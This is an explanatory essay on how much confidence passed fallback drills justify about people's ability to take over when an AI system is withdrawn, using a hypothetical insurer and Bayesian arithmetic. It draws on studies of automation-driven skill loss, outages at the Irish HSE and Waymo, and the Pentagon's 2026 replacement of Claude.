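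Simple comparisons of reported deaths are biased against the Index, however, because countries with good health systems count more of their deaths and tend to have older populations, whom Covid-19 was more likely to kill. In a 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health*, Ledesma and colleagues instead used estimates of excess deaths, which include deaths not recorded as Covid-19, and adjusted for age and national income. They found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality. But the result did not hold with estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, and some of the researchers had helped to produce the Index.

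The Index probably measures something useful, and the early claims that it had failed completely were too strong. But a link across nearly 200 countries, even if real, is weak evidence that a particular country near the top can cope. The Index's researchers used public information, from which they could tell that the UK had pandemic plans and held exercises. They ranked the UK first in the world for rapid response, but could not take the Cygnus report's conclusion into account because the British government had not published it.

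## What a passed drill is worth as evidence

Suppose an insurer tells a regulator only that its claims desk passed its annual drill. The regulator doesn't know how many people work on the desk and had thought there was an even chance that they could take over from the AI. The pass should make the regulator more confident, but how much more depends on how often a desk that could not take over would pass the same drill.

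Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds that the desk has the capability are the probability that it does, divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 50 percent therefore means odds of 1. After a pass:

odds after = odds before × P(pass | capability) ÷ P(pass | no capability)

The vertical bar means "given". The likelihood ratio of a pass is the probability that a capable desk passes divided by the probability that an incapable desk passes. If the ratio is 1, capable and incapable desks pass equally often, so a pass is not evidence that a desk is capable.

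### An easy drill and a hard one

In a hypothetical group of 200 insurers, 100 have a desk that could take over and 100 do not. All 200 run a scripted drill on a date everyone knows, using a small batch of old claims. The drill is so easy that, with pass rates invented to show the calculation, 95 of the capable desks pass and so do 90 of the others. Of the 185 desks that pass, 95 are capable, or about 51 percent, so a regulator who started at 50 percent learns almost nothing from a pass.

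The insurers then run a hard drill, in which the regular staff handle all of an ordinary day's claims without notice. Some capable desks fail because they have a bad day, which leaves 80 that pass, along with only 10 incapable desks. Of the 90 desks that pass, 80 (about 89 percent) are capable.

| Drill | Capable desks that pass | Incapable desks that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
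|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| Hard | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% | 18% |

The hard drill is far more informative than the scripted drill, though an insurer could reasonably complain that it is less fair, since it fails 20 capable desks and the scripted drill fails only five. The scripted drill is mainly useful when a desk fails it, which is rare.

Either pass could be reported as "evidence of readiness", though one has a ratio of 1.06 and the other a ratio of 8. A NASA technical memorandum contains a warning that labeling something as evidence does not make it special.

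How much confidence a pass justifies also depends on the initial estimate. An auditor who gave the desk a 10 percent chance of being ready should raise that to 47 percent after it passes the hard drill, which still makes it slightly more likely that the desk isn't ready. Someone who knows that the desk has only fifteen people should start close to zero. If that desk reports a pass, it makes sense to ask how it managed, since it may have borrowed 35 people for the day.

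A board can ask much the same question without numbers. Philosophers call a belief "sensitive" if, roughly, the person would not have held it if it were false. Enoch and Spectre's *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law* gives the example of someone who sees that a table is red. The belief seems fine until we learn that the table would have looked red even if it had been another color. After a scripted drill, the board's belief that the desk is ready has the same defect, because the board would very probably have believed it even if the desk were not ready.

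### Why repeated passes can mislead

If results were independent from year to year, passing the scripted drill ten years in a row would raise the regulator's belief that an insurer's desk is capable from 50 percent to only 63 percent. About 60 of the 100 capable desks would pass every time (0.95¹⁰), but so would about 35 of the 100 incapable ones (0.9¹⁰). Even on the generous assumption of independence, it would take 39 scripted passes to provide as much evidence as one pass in the hard drill.

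But the ten drills share one script. If an understaffed desk passed the first drill because the batch of claims was small, it will pass the second for the same reason. In the extreme case, the same 90 incapable desks and 95 capable desks pass every year. Ten passes then provide no more evidence than one, and the regulator's estimate should stay at 51 percent. The true figure is between 51 and 63 percent, probably near the bottom of that range, because the later drills repeat whatever hid the weakness in the first.

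Hard drills can have this problem too. If the ten incapable desks passed by luck (for instance, because few claims came in that day), a second drill on another random day would expose most of them, and two independent passes would raise the regulator's belief to about 98 percent. But if those desks passed because the drill never tested the payment system, they would pass again, and the belief would stay at 89 percent. Repeating a drill therefore provides much more evidence if the organizers change what it leaves out.

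A record can also mislead if it omits failures. Suppose an insurer may repeat the hard drill until it passes, and reports only the pass. With three independent attempts, an incapable desk has a 27 percent chance of passing at least once, and a capable desk is almost certain to. The reported pass then supports about 79 percent confidence that the desk is capable. With ten attempts, the figure falls to 61 percent, less than ten independent scripted passes would justify. Repeating a failed drill is reasonable if the insurer has fixed something between attempts, but the regulator needs to know about the failures to judge the pass.

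### What a clean record can rule out

Another way to read a run of passes is to ask how unreliable the desk could be and still have produced it. This needs no starting belief. If a desk fails a proportion *p* of drills, independently each time, its chance of passing *n* drills in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence:

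*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Drills passed, with no failures | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For larger numbers, dividing 3 by the number of drills gives nearly the same answer.

A desk that would fail slightly more than half its drills would still pass four in a row about once in 20 attempts. Four clean drills, perhaps four years of work, therefore can't rule out a desk that bad. The desk may well be excellent, but the record alone is too short to show it.

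The formula also holds only if the drills are representative of real reversions. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for building more rigorous safety arguments, sets the same condition for software tests. Random tests can justify a claim about how often a system fails on demand if they follow its "operational profile", the mix of situations in which it will be used. For the claims desk, that mix would include Mondays, the weeks after a big storm and mornings when half the team has flu. If all thirty passes came on quiet Tuesdays, the limit of about 10 percent on the desk's failure rate would apply only to quiet Tuesdays.

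A reviewer should also doubt the scoring. *Assurance 2.0* asks whether the "test oracle", which decides if a result counts as right, is itself correct. If the insurer counts a drill as passed once the manual process has started, thirty passes put an upper limit on how often the process fails to start, but not on the size of the backlog.

Even with good drills, an insurer that runs one a quarter would need seven and a half years to complete thirty. By then, some of the handlers who passed the early drills will have left, and those who remain may have had less practice at deciding claims without the AI. The insurer would in effect be combining results from different desks, so it can't rely on a long record of passes and needs each drill to be as informative as possible.

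### Probative blindness

A drill with a likelihood ratio close to 1 does harm when it makes people confident, but not if everybody treats it as practice. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes safety activities that provide assurance even where it is unwarranted, a phenomenon it terms "probative blindness" ("probative" means serving as proof). Rae and Alexander see it both in accident analyses and in daily safety work. They aim to describe its features well enough that organizations can examine their current activities without waiting for an accident.

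In the example of the 200 insurers, a scripted pass should raise the regulator's confidence from 50 to 51 percent. If it rises to 90 percent, nearly all of the increase is unwarranted, because the drill was unlikely to reveal a problem even if there was one.

The idea is a few years older than their paper. In the conference keynote *Probative blindness*, McDermid (2014) discussed how safety activity can fail to update beliefs about safety. A few weeks later, Peter Bishop of the safety consultancy Adelard summed up the talk on an engineers' mailing list as being about people "ignoring or not seeking contrary evidence". These are different faults. An organization that runs an easy drill isn't seeking contrary evidence, whereas the Manchester police obtained some in Winchester Accord but explained it away.

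Explaining failures away weakens the evidence from even a good drill. Suppose insurers run the hard drill but excuse half of all failures and report them as passes. They then report passes for 90 percent of capable desks and 55 percent of incapable ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 1.6, and a reported pass justifies only 62 percent confidence that the desk is capable. If an insurer would excuse every failure, its report contains no information about the desk, however demanding the drill was.

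Bishop (2014), in *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, suggested that the idea could well apply to that fire. Matthew Squair, another engineer in the discussion, had argued that plenty of information about the danger was available, and that both the 787 team and the Federal Aviation Administration had misunderstood the value and limits of testing. These are engineers' opinions, not findings of the investigation, but they describe a plausible way for a manufacturer and its regulator to make the same mistake.

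A similar dispute has begun over AI. Several leading AI developers have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. A safety case gives the reasoning and evidence that a particular use of a system carries an acceptable risk. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that much of the research on these cases treats a model as safe to release because its developer could not find problems at that point. They contrast this with aerospace, where the case for an aircraft rests on engineering decisions throughout its development as well as on the fact that it didn't crash in testing. They warn that without that broader work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its readers already wanted to conclude.

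Their criticism is strongest where the tests are weak. Finding no problems is good evidence if the tests would very probably have found any that existed, and developers could reply that they are working on such tests. But the broader point also applies to the insurer. A list of who works on the claims desk and how many claims each person decided last month would reveal the missing 35 people much more reliably than passing ten scripted drills.

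### Estimating the numbers

Nobody knows these probabilities. No insurer has drilled 100 incapable desks to see how many would pass, and the figures of 90 and 10 percent could make a guess look like a measurement.

Safety researchers largely share this concern. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work, because this is very hard to measure. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) likewise describes how hard it is to get statistically meaningful data on what safety cases achieve. Even a terrible accident does not supply the missing probability. Skeptics can point to the Royal Air Force Nimrod lost over Afghanistan in September 2006, when leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe and all 14 people on board died (Haddon-Cave, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017). But to learn how often unsafe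 aircraft get through, researchers would also have to count the ones that a safety case stopped, and those never crashed. Drills have the same problem, since a false pass usually becomes visible only in a real reversion.

However, a rough estimate of the pass rate among incapable desks is often enough. A capable desk can't pass more than 100 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by that rate. If 90 percent of incapable desks would pass, the ratio is at most 1.11, and a regulator who started out 50 percent confident that a desk was capable should not go above 53 percent. A rough estimate is also enough to distinguish the scripted drill from the hard one. If the true rate for the scripted drill is anywhere between 80 and 95 percent, a pass supports between 50 and 54 percent confidence. For the hard drill, a rate between 5 and 20 percent supports between 80 and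 94 percent.

The regulator can argue from the drill's design roughly how much a pass is worth as evidence, by taking a specific weakness and asking whether it could have caused a failure. Suppose the desk has too few people. A drill in which five handlers decide 100 old claims would go just as well on a desk of 15 as on a desk of 50, so it can't detect the shortage. In a drill where the AI is off all day and only regular staff may help, a desk of 15 will almost certainly fall behind. Advance notice matters for similar reasons, as Casner's experiment with airline pilots showed.

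Forensic laboratories have had a similar debate. In most proficiency tests, analysts know they are being tested, and the packaging and paperwork differ from those of ordinary cases. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that this may inflate accuracy rates, and that scholars have found the tests too easy. A good score on such a test is therefore weaker evidence of ability than the same score on a case the analyst believed was real.

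A regulator does not have to calculate probabilities every time to judge what a passed drill shows. Hunt, a mathematician, and Mostyn, an English judge, make a modest version of this argument about courts in *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding* (2019), a response to a Court of Appeal decision that attacked probabilistic reasoning. They argue that the laws of probability help judges avoid contradicting themselves, but they do not claim that a Bayesian approach is sufficient or even necessary for finding facts well. A regulator who accepts that an unready desk would almost certainly have passed makes a mistake by treating the pass as proof of readiness, whatever the exact numbers are.

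Stating more than one claim can also help. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) described engineers who claim a very low probability of failure, such as one in ten million, and add a weaker backup claim, such as one in ten thousand, that would hold even if the first were wrong. Regulators like to see the backup, and Strigini thinks they are right. Suppose the insurer is 60 percent sure that its desk would fail in at most a tenth of reversions. If it knows nothing else, it has to assume the desk would always fail if that claim is wrong, so the overall chance of failure could be as high as 46 percent (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1). If it is also 90 percent sure that the desk would fail in at most half of reversions, the worst case drops to 31 percent (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1).

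The first weakness of arguing from a drill's design, though, is that the drill may not be run as planned. When a forensic laboratory began slipping blind tests into its toxicology casework in 2015, analysts could spot them. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that the handwriting on the forms was too neat, so the quality staff started writing messily or with their other hand. Unusual packaging also gave tests away. Someone who had read only the plan would have called these tests blind and overestimated what a pass was worth.

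The argument also covers only the weaknesses that somebody thinks of. Facebook's engineers could have explained what their regional drills would detect, but they had not simulated losing the whole network connecting those regions. An outside reviewer may think of more weaknesses than the drill's designers did, but will also miss some.

Asking experts to estimate the likelihood ratio may not help much. Rae and Alexander (2017) conclude in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* that experts' estimates of risk are no more accurate than other people's, and that methods for combining several experts' estimates do not make them more valid. These methods do make people more confident in the result. A panel that agreed on a likelihood ratio for the insurer's drill could therefore be another case of probative blindness.

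These weaknesses matter most for hard drills. If a reviewer thinks that 90 percent of incapable desks would pass, and the truth is 99 percent, a pass is nearly worthless as evidence either way. But if the reviewer thinks 1 percent and the truth is 10 percent, a pass should leave the reviewer 89 percent confident that the desk is capable instead of 99 percent, and the chance that a passing desk is incapable is about nine times higher than it seemed. Incapable desks also vary widely. A desk of 48 people can decide 1,920 claims and might pass on a slightly quiet day, while a desk of fifteen has almost no chance. Reasoning from a drill's design is therefore much better at exposing an easy drill than at certifying a hard one. To certify a hard drill, an insurer would need some actual results, such as those of a team it knows to lack the capability.

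## What people must do in a real reversion

Real reversions can provide some results that drills lack. They may last for months, with the full volume of work arriving every day. The people who take over may have to work without their usual records and use skills they have hardly practiced in years.

On the insurer's claims desk, three of the fifteen handlers are on leave or ill on a typical day. The other twelve hold a two-hour drill with 60 old claims. Each handler decides 40 claims in an eight-hour day, or five an hour, so the twelve could clear 120 in two hours. They finish the 60 in one hour, and the desk passes.

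In a real reversion, about 500 claims would arrive every two hours, so the drill applied only 12 percent of the normal load. The twelve handlers can clear 480 of the day's 2,000 claims, leaving 1,520 unprocessed. The table shows what happens if they take claims in order of arrival.

| Working days without the AI | Claims waiting | Wait for the newest claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,520 | 3 working days |
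| 5 | 7,600 | 16 working days |
| 20 | 30,400 | 63 working days |

After four weeks, a new claimant would wait about three months. The insurer would then need 50 people deciding claims to stop the backlog from growing, and 88 to clear it within another 20 working days.

Twelve-hour days would raise the desk's output to 720 claims, still 1,280 short, and only if the handlers worked as quickly in the last hour as in the first, week after week. The insurer could also put urgent claims first, but someone would have to look at every new claim to find them. At one minute each, sorting 2,000 claims takes 33 hours, or the whole eight-hour day for about four of the twelve handlers. The desk would then decide only about 310 claims a day. The backlog would grow faster, but sorting is probably still the right choice, because a family with a flooded kitchen would no longer wait behind thousands of minor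 claims.

### Irish hospitals without computers

In the early hours of May 14, 2021, criminals set off ransomware in the network of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service. Ransomware encrypts files so that the victim will pay to recover them. The HSE switched off all its IT systems to limit the damage. Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, scans, email and networked phones, and many went back to pen and paper.

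A doctor can write a prescription on paper, but a blank sheet doesn't list the patient's allergies or show last month's scan. Laboratories could still analyze samples, but without electronic links, people had to deliver the results by hand or by phone. These steps take only a few minutes each, but a hospital repeats them for every patient. Hospitals kept emergency care going and canceled many outpatient appointments, and some cancer patients went to private hospitals for radiotherapy.

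The attackers released the decryption key within a week, without being paid a ransom. Restoring about 99 percent of the applications still took until September 21, more than four months after the attack, according to PwC's independent review for the HSE. PwC thought recovery would probably have taken considerably longer without the key. As systems came back, staff had to keep treating new patients while entering the information they had recorded on paper.

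PwC concluded that the HSE was poorly prepared for an attack on this scale. The case shows what a long reversion demands, but it isn't an example of a drill that misled anyone. The insurer would face similar problems with claims the AI had half finished, since handlers might have to phone claimants to ask for the same documents again.

### What hospitals practice for

Hospitals often prepare for other kinds of emergency. *A comparison of command center activations versus disaster drills at three institutions* (2016) covers two academic hospitals and one community hospital from January 2013 to October 2015. They held 126 drills and opened their command centers for 136 real or planned events, about one event per hospital every three weeks.

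The most common reasons for opening a command center were severe weather (25 percent), maintenance failures (20 percent) and planned mass gatherings (17 percent). The most common drills were process tests (33 percent), hazardous materials (22 percent) and fires inside the hospital (15 percent). According to the study, computer outages and building failures may disrupt a hospital far more than the rare disasters that exercises often simulate.

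Frequency alone is a poor guide to what a hospital should practice. Fires are rare but can kill many people quickly, and a hospital that deals with several storms a year already gets practice from them. The study also found that descriptions of drills were often vague, so some of the process tests may have been useful preparation for a maintenance failure. But a hospital that mainly practices for chemical spills and fires would learn little about running its wards on paper for a month.

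### When every request arrives at once

A fallback can also fail within minutes if too many people or machines need it at once. Waymo's driverless cars normally make their own decisions, but a car that is unsure can ask a remote worker for help. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark.

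Waymo said afterwards that its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but that they sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and many requests came at once, which created a backlog. Some cars stopped in the road until they received an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service until the next day.

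A hypothetical team shows why the timing of requests matters. Ten remote workers who need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 a minute. If 600 cars each send a request, spread evenly over an hour, the team works at half its capacity. If the same 600 requests arrive within a minute, the last car waits about half an hour. The team would easily pass an exercise that spread the requests over the hour.

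Waymo's explanation did not include the number of requests or the waiting times, so outsiders can't tell how many more workers would have been enough. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This reduces the demand on remote staff but leaves more decisions to the cars. It may be more practical than employing hundreds of people for a rare event.

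The insurer could have the same problem if a storm damaged its AI supplier's data center and also doubled the number of claims. With 4,000 claims arriving a day, the twelve handlers would fall behind by 3,520 a day.

### Skills that people stop using

All these figures depend on each handler still being able to decide 40 claims a day without the AI. But after several years with the AI, some handlers may never have decided an ordinary claim from start to finish.

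Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator. Only two said they at least sometimes practiced with the autopilot and its guidance display both off, yet the group's control of the aircraft was mostly intact. The pilots strayed once in 48 attempts to follow an assigned course on arrival without these aids.

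The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When they navigated without the flight computer, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't land must abandon the approach. Six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of the errors the researchers described.

The researchers also disabled the warning system without telling the pilots and introduced three instrument faults. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude. All but one followed a false airspeed reading until the stall warning went off. Pilots who said they sometimes practiced handling puzzling instrument readings did no better.

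Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots before they started to rely on automation, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. But its results match a 1971 experiment in which newly trained pilots stopped flying for four months. Those pilots kept most of their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognize abnormal situations deteriorated significantly. Deciding an insurance claim is probably more like navigating than holding an aircraft steady, because a handler has to remember what to check next and notice when a document doesn't fit.

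### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known study of AI and skill loss concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI system to point out possible growths. The centers then used the AI on some days and switched it off on others. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

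In the three months before they started using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

However, the patients and the workload had changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, so the centers took more patients from the waiting list, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, a lower rate than before they had it. Loss of skill or attention could explain part of this, but so could patients with fewer adenomas or doctors with less time.

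In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may move their attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably takes over one part. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills needed without the tool, and recommend scheduled practice with the AI off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was designed to generate hypotheses and could not settle the question.

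A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of patients before the AI was introduced and 27.2 percent after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent. Neither change was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

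The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and they may have been less watchful when it was off. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this effect could fade once the AI is permanently removed. But the experienced doctors in their study had found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes a small loss hard to detect.

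Even a temporary effect would matter to the insurer, because handlers would perform worst in the first days of a reversion. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

### Experiments that take the AI away

Randomized experiments can isolate the effect of AI, though most so far have covered only short periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people 15 fraction problems. Some had help from GPT-5 on the first 12 and then lost it without warning. This group solved 57 percent of the last three, compared with 74 percent for people who worked alone throughout.

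Part of this gap probably came from the researchers excluding people who couldn't do fractions. The AI could hide this inability, so this exclusion removed more weak participants from the group without AI. In a second experiment, the researchers checked everyone's ability beforehand and found a smaller gap, with the AI group solving 71 percent of the problems and the group without AI solving 77 percent. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't show that hints are harmless.

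These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short a time for anyone to forget how to do fractions. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, and in the first experiment those who had used the AI skipped more problems after losing it. The results may therefore reflect effort more than skill. Claims handlers have stronger reasons to keep trying, but they would also have used their AI for years.

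Other results are mixed. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had chosen to use AI on logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not used it. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, but the AI users' scores with help still overestimated how they would do alone, which is a reason not to judge the claims desk by its performance while the AI is running. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment that found no later decline and a working paper on 26,811 Chinese students whose homework scores rose but closed-book exam scores fell after they adopted AI.

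### An accounting firm that gave up its software

The case closest to the insurer's is that of a firm that had automated its fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of assets such as buildings and machines. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes how managers decided to discontinue the software, although it seemed to work well. According to Aalto University's *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI*, the firm then realized its employees could no longer perform core accounting tasks. iTnews' *AI and skillsets* reports that this caused major problems for clients.

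*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a later study of the case, explains how this could happen without anyone noticing. As staff relied more on the software, they and the firm became complacent. They paid less attention to what the software was doing, checked its output less carefully and did less to maintain their competence. Their skills then eroded, and neither workers nor managers necessarily recognized it.

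A case study of one firm can't show how common the problem is, but it does suggest that the insurer should not rely on asking its handlers whether they could still do the work. Even a moderate loss of speed would be expensive. If out-of-practice handlers could decide only 30 claims a day, the insurer would need 67 of them instead of 50.

### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

An organization may let these skills decline even if it understands the risk. Gan and Gan (2026) show this in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, using a model of people who look for errors with an automatic checker's help. The organization chooses how much to spend on practice and training, and it bears the full cost of every error it misses.

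In the model, evidence from different sources adds up. People without special training contribute 0.25 units, trained skill contributes *K*, and the checker contributes *C*. With false alarms on 5 percent of correct work, the chance of detecting an error is

Φ(√(0.25 + *K* + *C*) − 1.645)

where Φ converts a score on the standard bell curve into a probability. The best checker in the example contributes 16 units, and the organization that has it keeps only 0.48 units of human skill. Together they detect 99.3 percent of errors. When the checker fails, *C* drops to zero and detection falls to 21.5 percent.

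Training improves detection less when the checker is good. With the best checker, raising skill from 0.48 to 5.12 units would increase detection only from 99.3 to 99.9 percent. With the weakest checker, which contributes 2.25 units, the same training would increase detection from 53 to 87 percent. The table shows how much skill each organization keeps after the checker has worked for a long time, and what happens when the checker fails.

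| Checker | Human skill kept | Errors detected with checker | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Over a long history that includes failures, the organization with the best checker misses fewer errors than the one with the weakest checker (8.8 percent compared with 15.0 percent), so it isn't being careless. But during failures it misses more (41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent). A regulator who cares about those periods could require every organization to be able to detect at least half of all errors without its checker. In the example, this would raise the costs of the organization with the best checker by about 15 percent.

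An organization can also accept more false alarms during a failure. If people flag 20 percent of correct work instead of 5 percent, detection at the start of the failure rises from 21.5 to 50.6 percent. This would be difficult on the claims desk, where every false alarm takes time from handlers who are already falling behind. The model covers only how accurately people find errors, so it leaves out the backlog.

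The percentages come from simulations with chosen parameters, so they do not predict what would happen at a real company. Gan and Gan acknowledge that existing evidence does not isolate the mechanism and that in some jobs a better tool makes human expertise more valuable. Training can also replace the practice that automation removes. US nuclear regulators require reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their licenses active.

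But new training takes time to help. Suppose an organization loses 10 percent of its skill each period, and training that starts when the checker fails doesn't help until four periods later. To have one unit of skill left in the last period before the training helps, the organization must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37 units. The same arithmetic applies to staff numbers. If a tenth of the insurer's handlers left each month during a reversion and replacements took four months to train, the insurer would need 69 practiced handlers on the first day to still have 50 in the fourth month.

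## Two withdrawals of AI in 2026

The insurer's withdrawal is hypothetical, but in 2026 the US military had to give up Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic that many of its staff used every day. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that in late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the contract's terms of use. Anthropic wanted to restrict uses connected with mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the software for "all lawful purposes". A senior Pentagon official predicted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (February 16, 2026) that disentangling the military from Anthropic would be very painful.

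### The orders and the six-month limit

On February 27, President Trump told the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's technology. Shortly afterwards, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was labeling the company a supply chain risk. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes Hegseth's order that, "effective immediately", no military contractor could do business with Anthropic.

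The military itself did not have to stop using Anthropic's AI immediately. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its AI services to another provider. According to a Reuters report in Air Force Times, he made the designation on March 3, and the ban on use by the Pentagon and its contractors was to follow a six-month phase-out. The deadline was therefore around the end of August or the start of September.

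Both sides had reason to avoid a sudden stop, because the US was at war with Iran and the military was using Claude in its operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools in the middle of major combat, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

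This was sensible in a war, but it meant that the withdrawal did not suddenly leave anyone to work without AI. The insurer would have a much easier time if its regulator let it run the old system for six months while connecting a new one.

### What the military had built on Claude

The hard part of replacing Claude was everything people had built around it. A source close to Palantir, the data company that hosted Claude on classified networks, told Scientific American that swapping the model itself was simple.

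Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyze intelligence and target weapons, was the most important example. Two people familiar with the system told Reuters that it relied on prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Elsewhere in the Pentagon, developers expected to lose AI agents they had built to sift large amounts of data.

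An official told Reuters that staff were now using tools such as Microsoft Excel to carry out by hand some tasks that Claude used to do, such as querying large datasets. This is the only public sign of people taking over the work. The official did not say how many tasks were involved, how much longer they took or how many mistakes people made, so the account shows that some staff had a manual method but not that it could keep up with the workload.

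Other staff delayed. A Pentagon technologist described colleagues "slow-rolling" the work of replacing Claude because they were still using it to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay too, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Some officials and contractors considered removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly. These choices may have been practical rather than defiant, since people who expect a ban to end soon have little reason to rebuild their work around a tool they consider worse.

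Any replacement also needed security approval. One contractor told Reuters that recertifying systems that ran on Anthropic's products could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe and has helped the military adopt chatbots, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. If he was right, the six-month limit was impossible to meet unless the Pentagon sped up its approvals.

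### When was Claude gone?

The Pentagon seems to have moved faster than Saunders expected, though it is somewhat unclear from the public accounts when it finished. On June 8, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems.

On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent had moved. He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him at length, but he does not say what the 90 percent measures. It could be systems, users or the amount of work, and the remaining 10 percent could include the hardest cases.

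*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean summary of the BBC's October 5 report, says the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but reportedly ran about two months late because Claude was in so many systems. The delay was probably closer to one month, since the BBC's report came only five weeks after the end of August.

Neither account makes clear whether Claude remained available in Maven for a while after the main work moved to other models. If it did, the change would look much safer than it was, because people who got stuck could have gone back to Claude. Michael's word "transitioned" could describe either case.

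On September 25, an appeals court declined to block the blacklisting, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court declines to block Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic* (2026). After that, staff who had been waiting for a reprieve had less reason to hope.

### Claims that the change went well

Michael said the move away from Anthropic had "been great". He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS on October 11 that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

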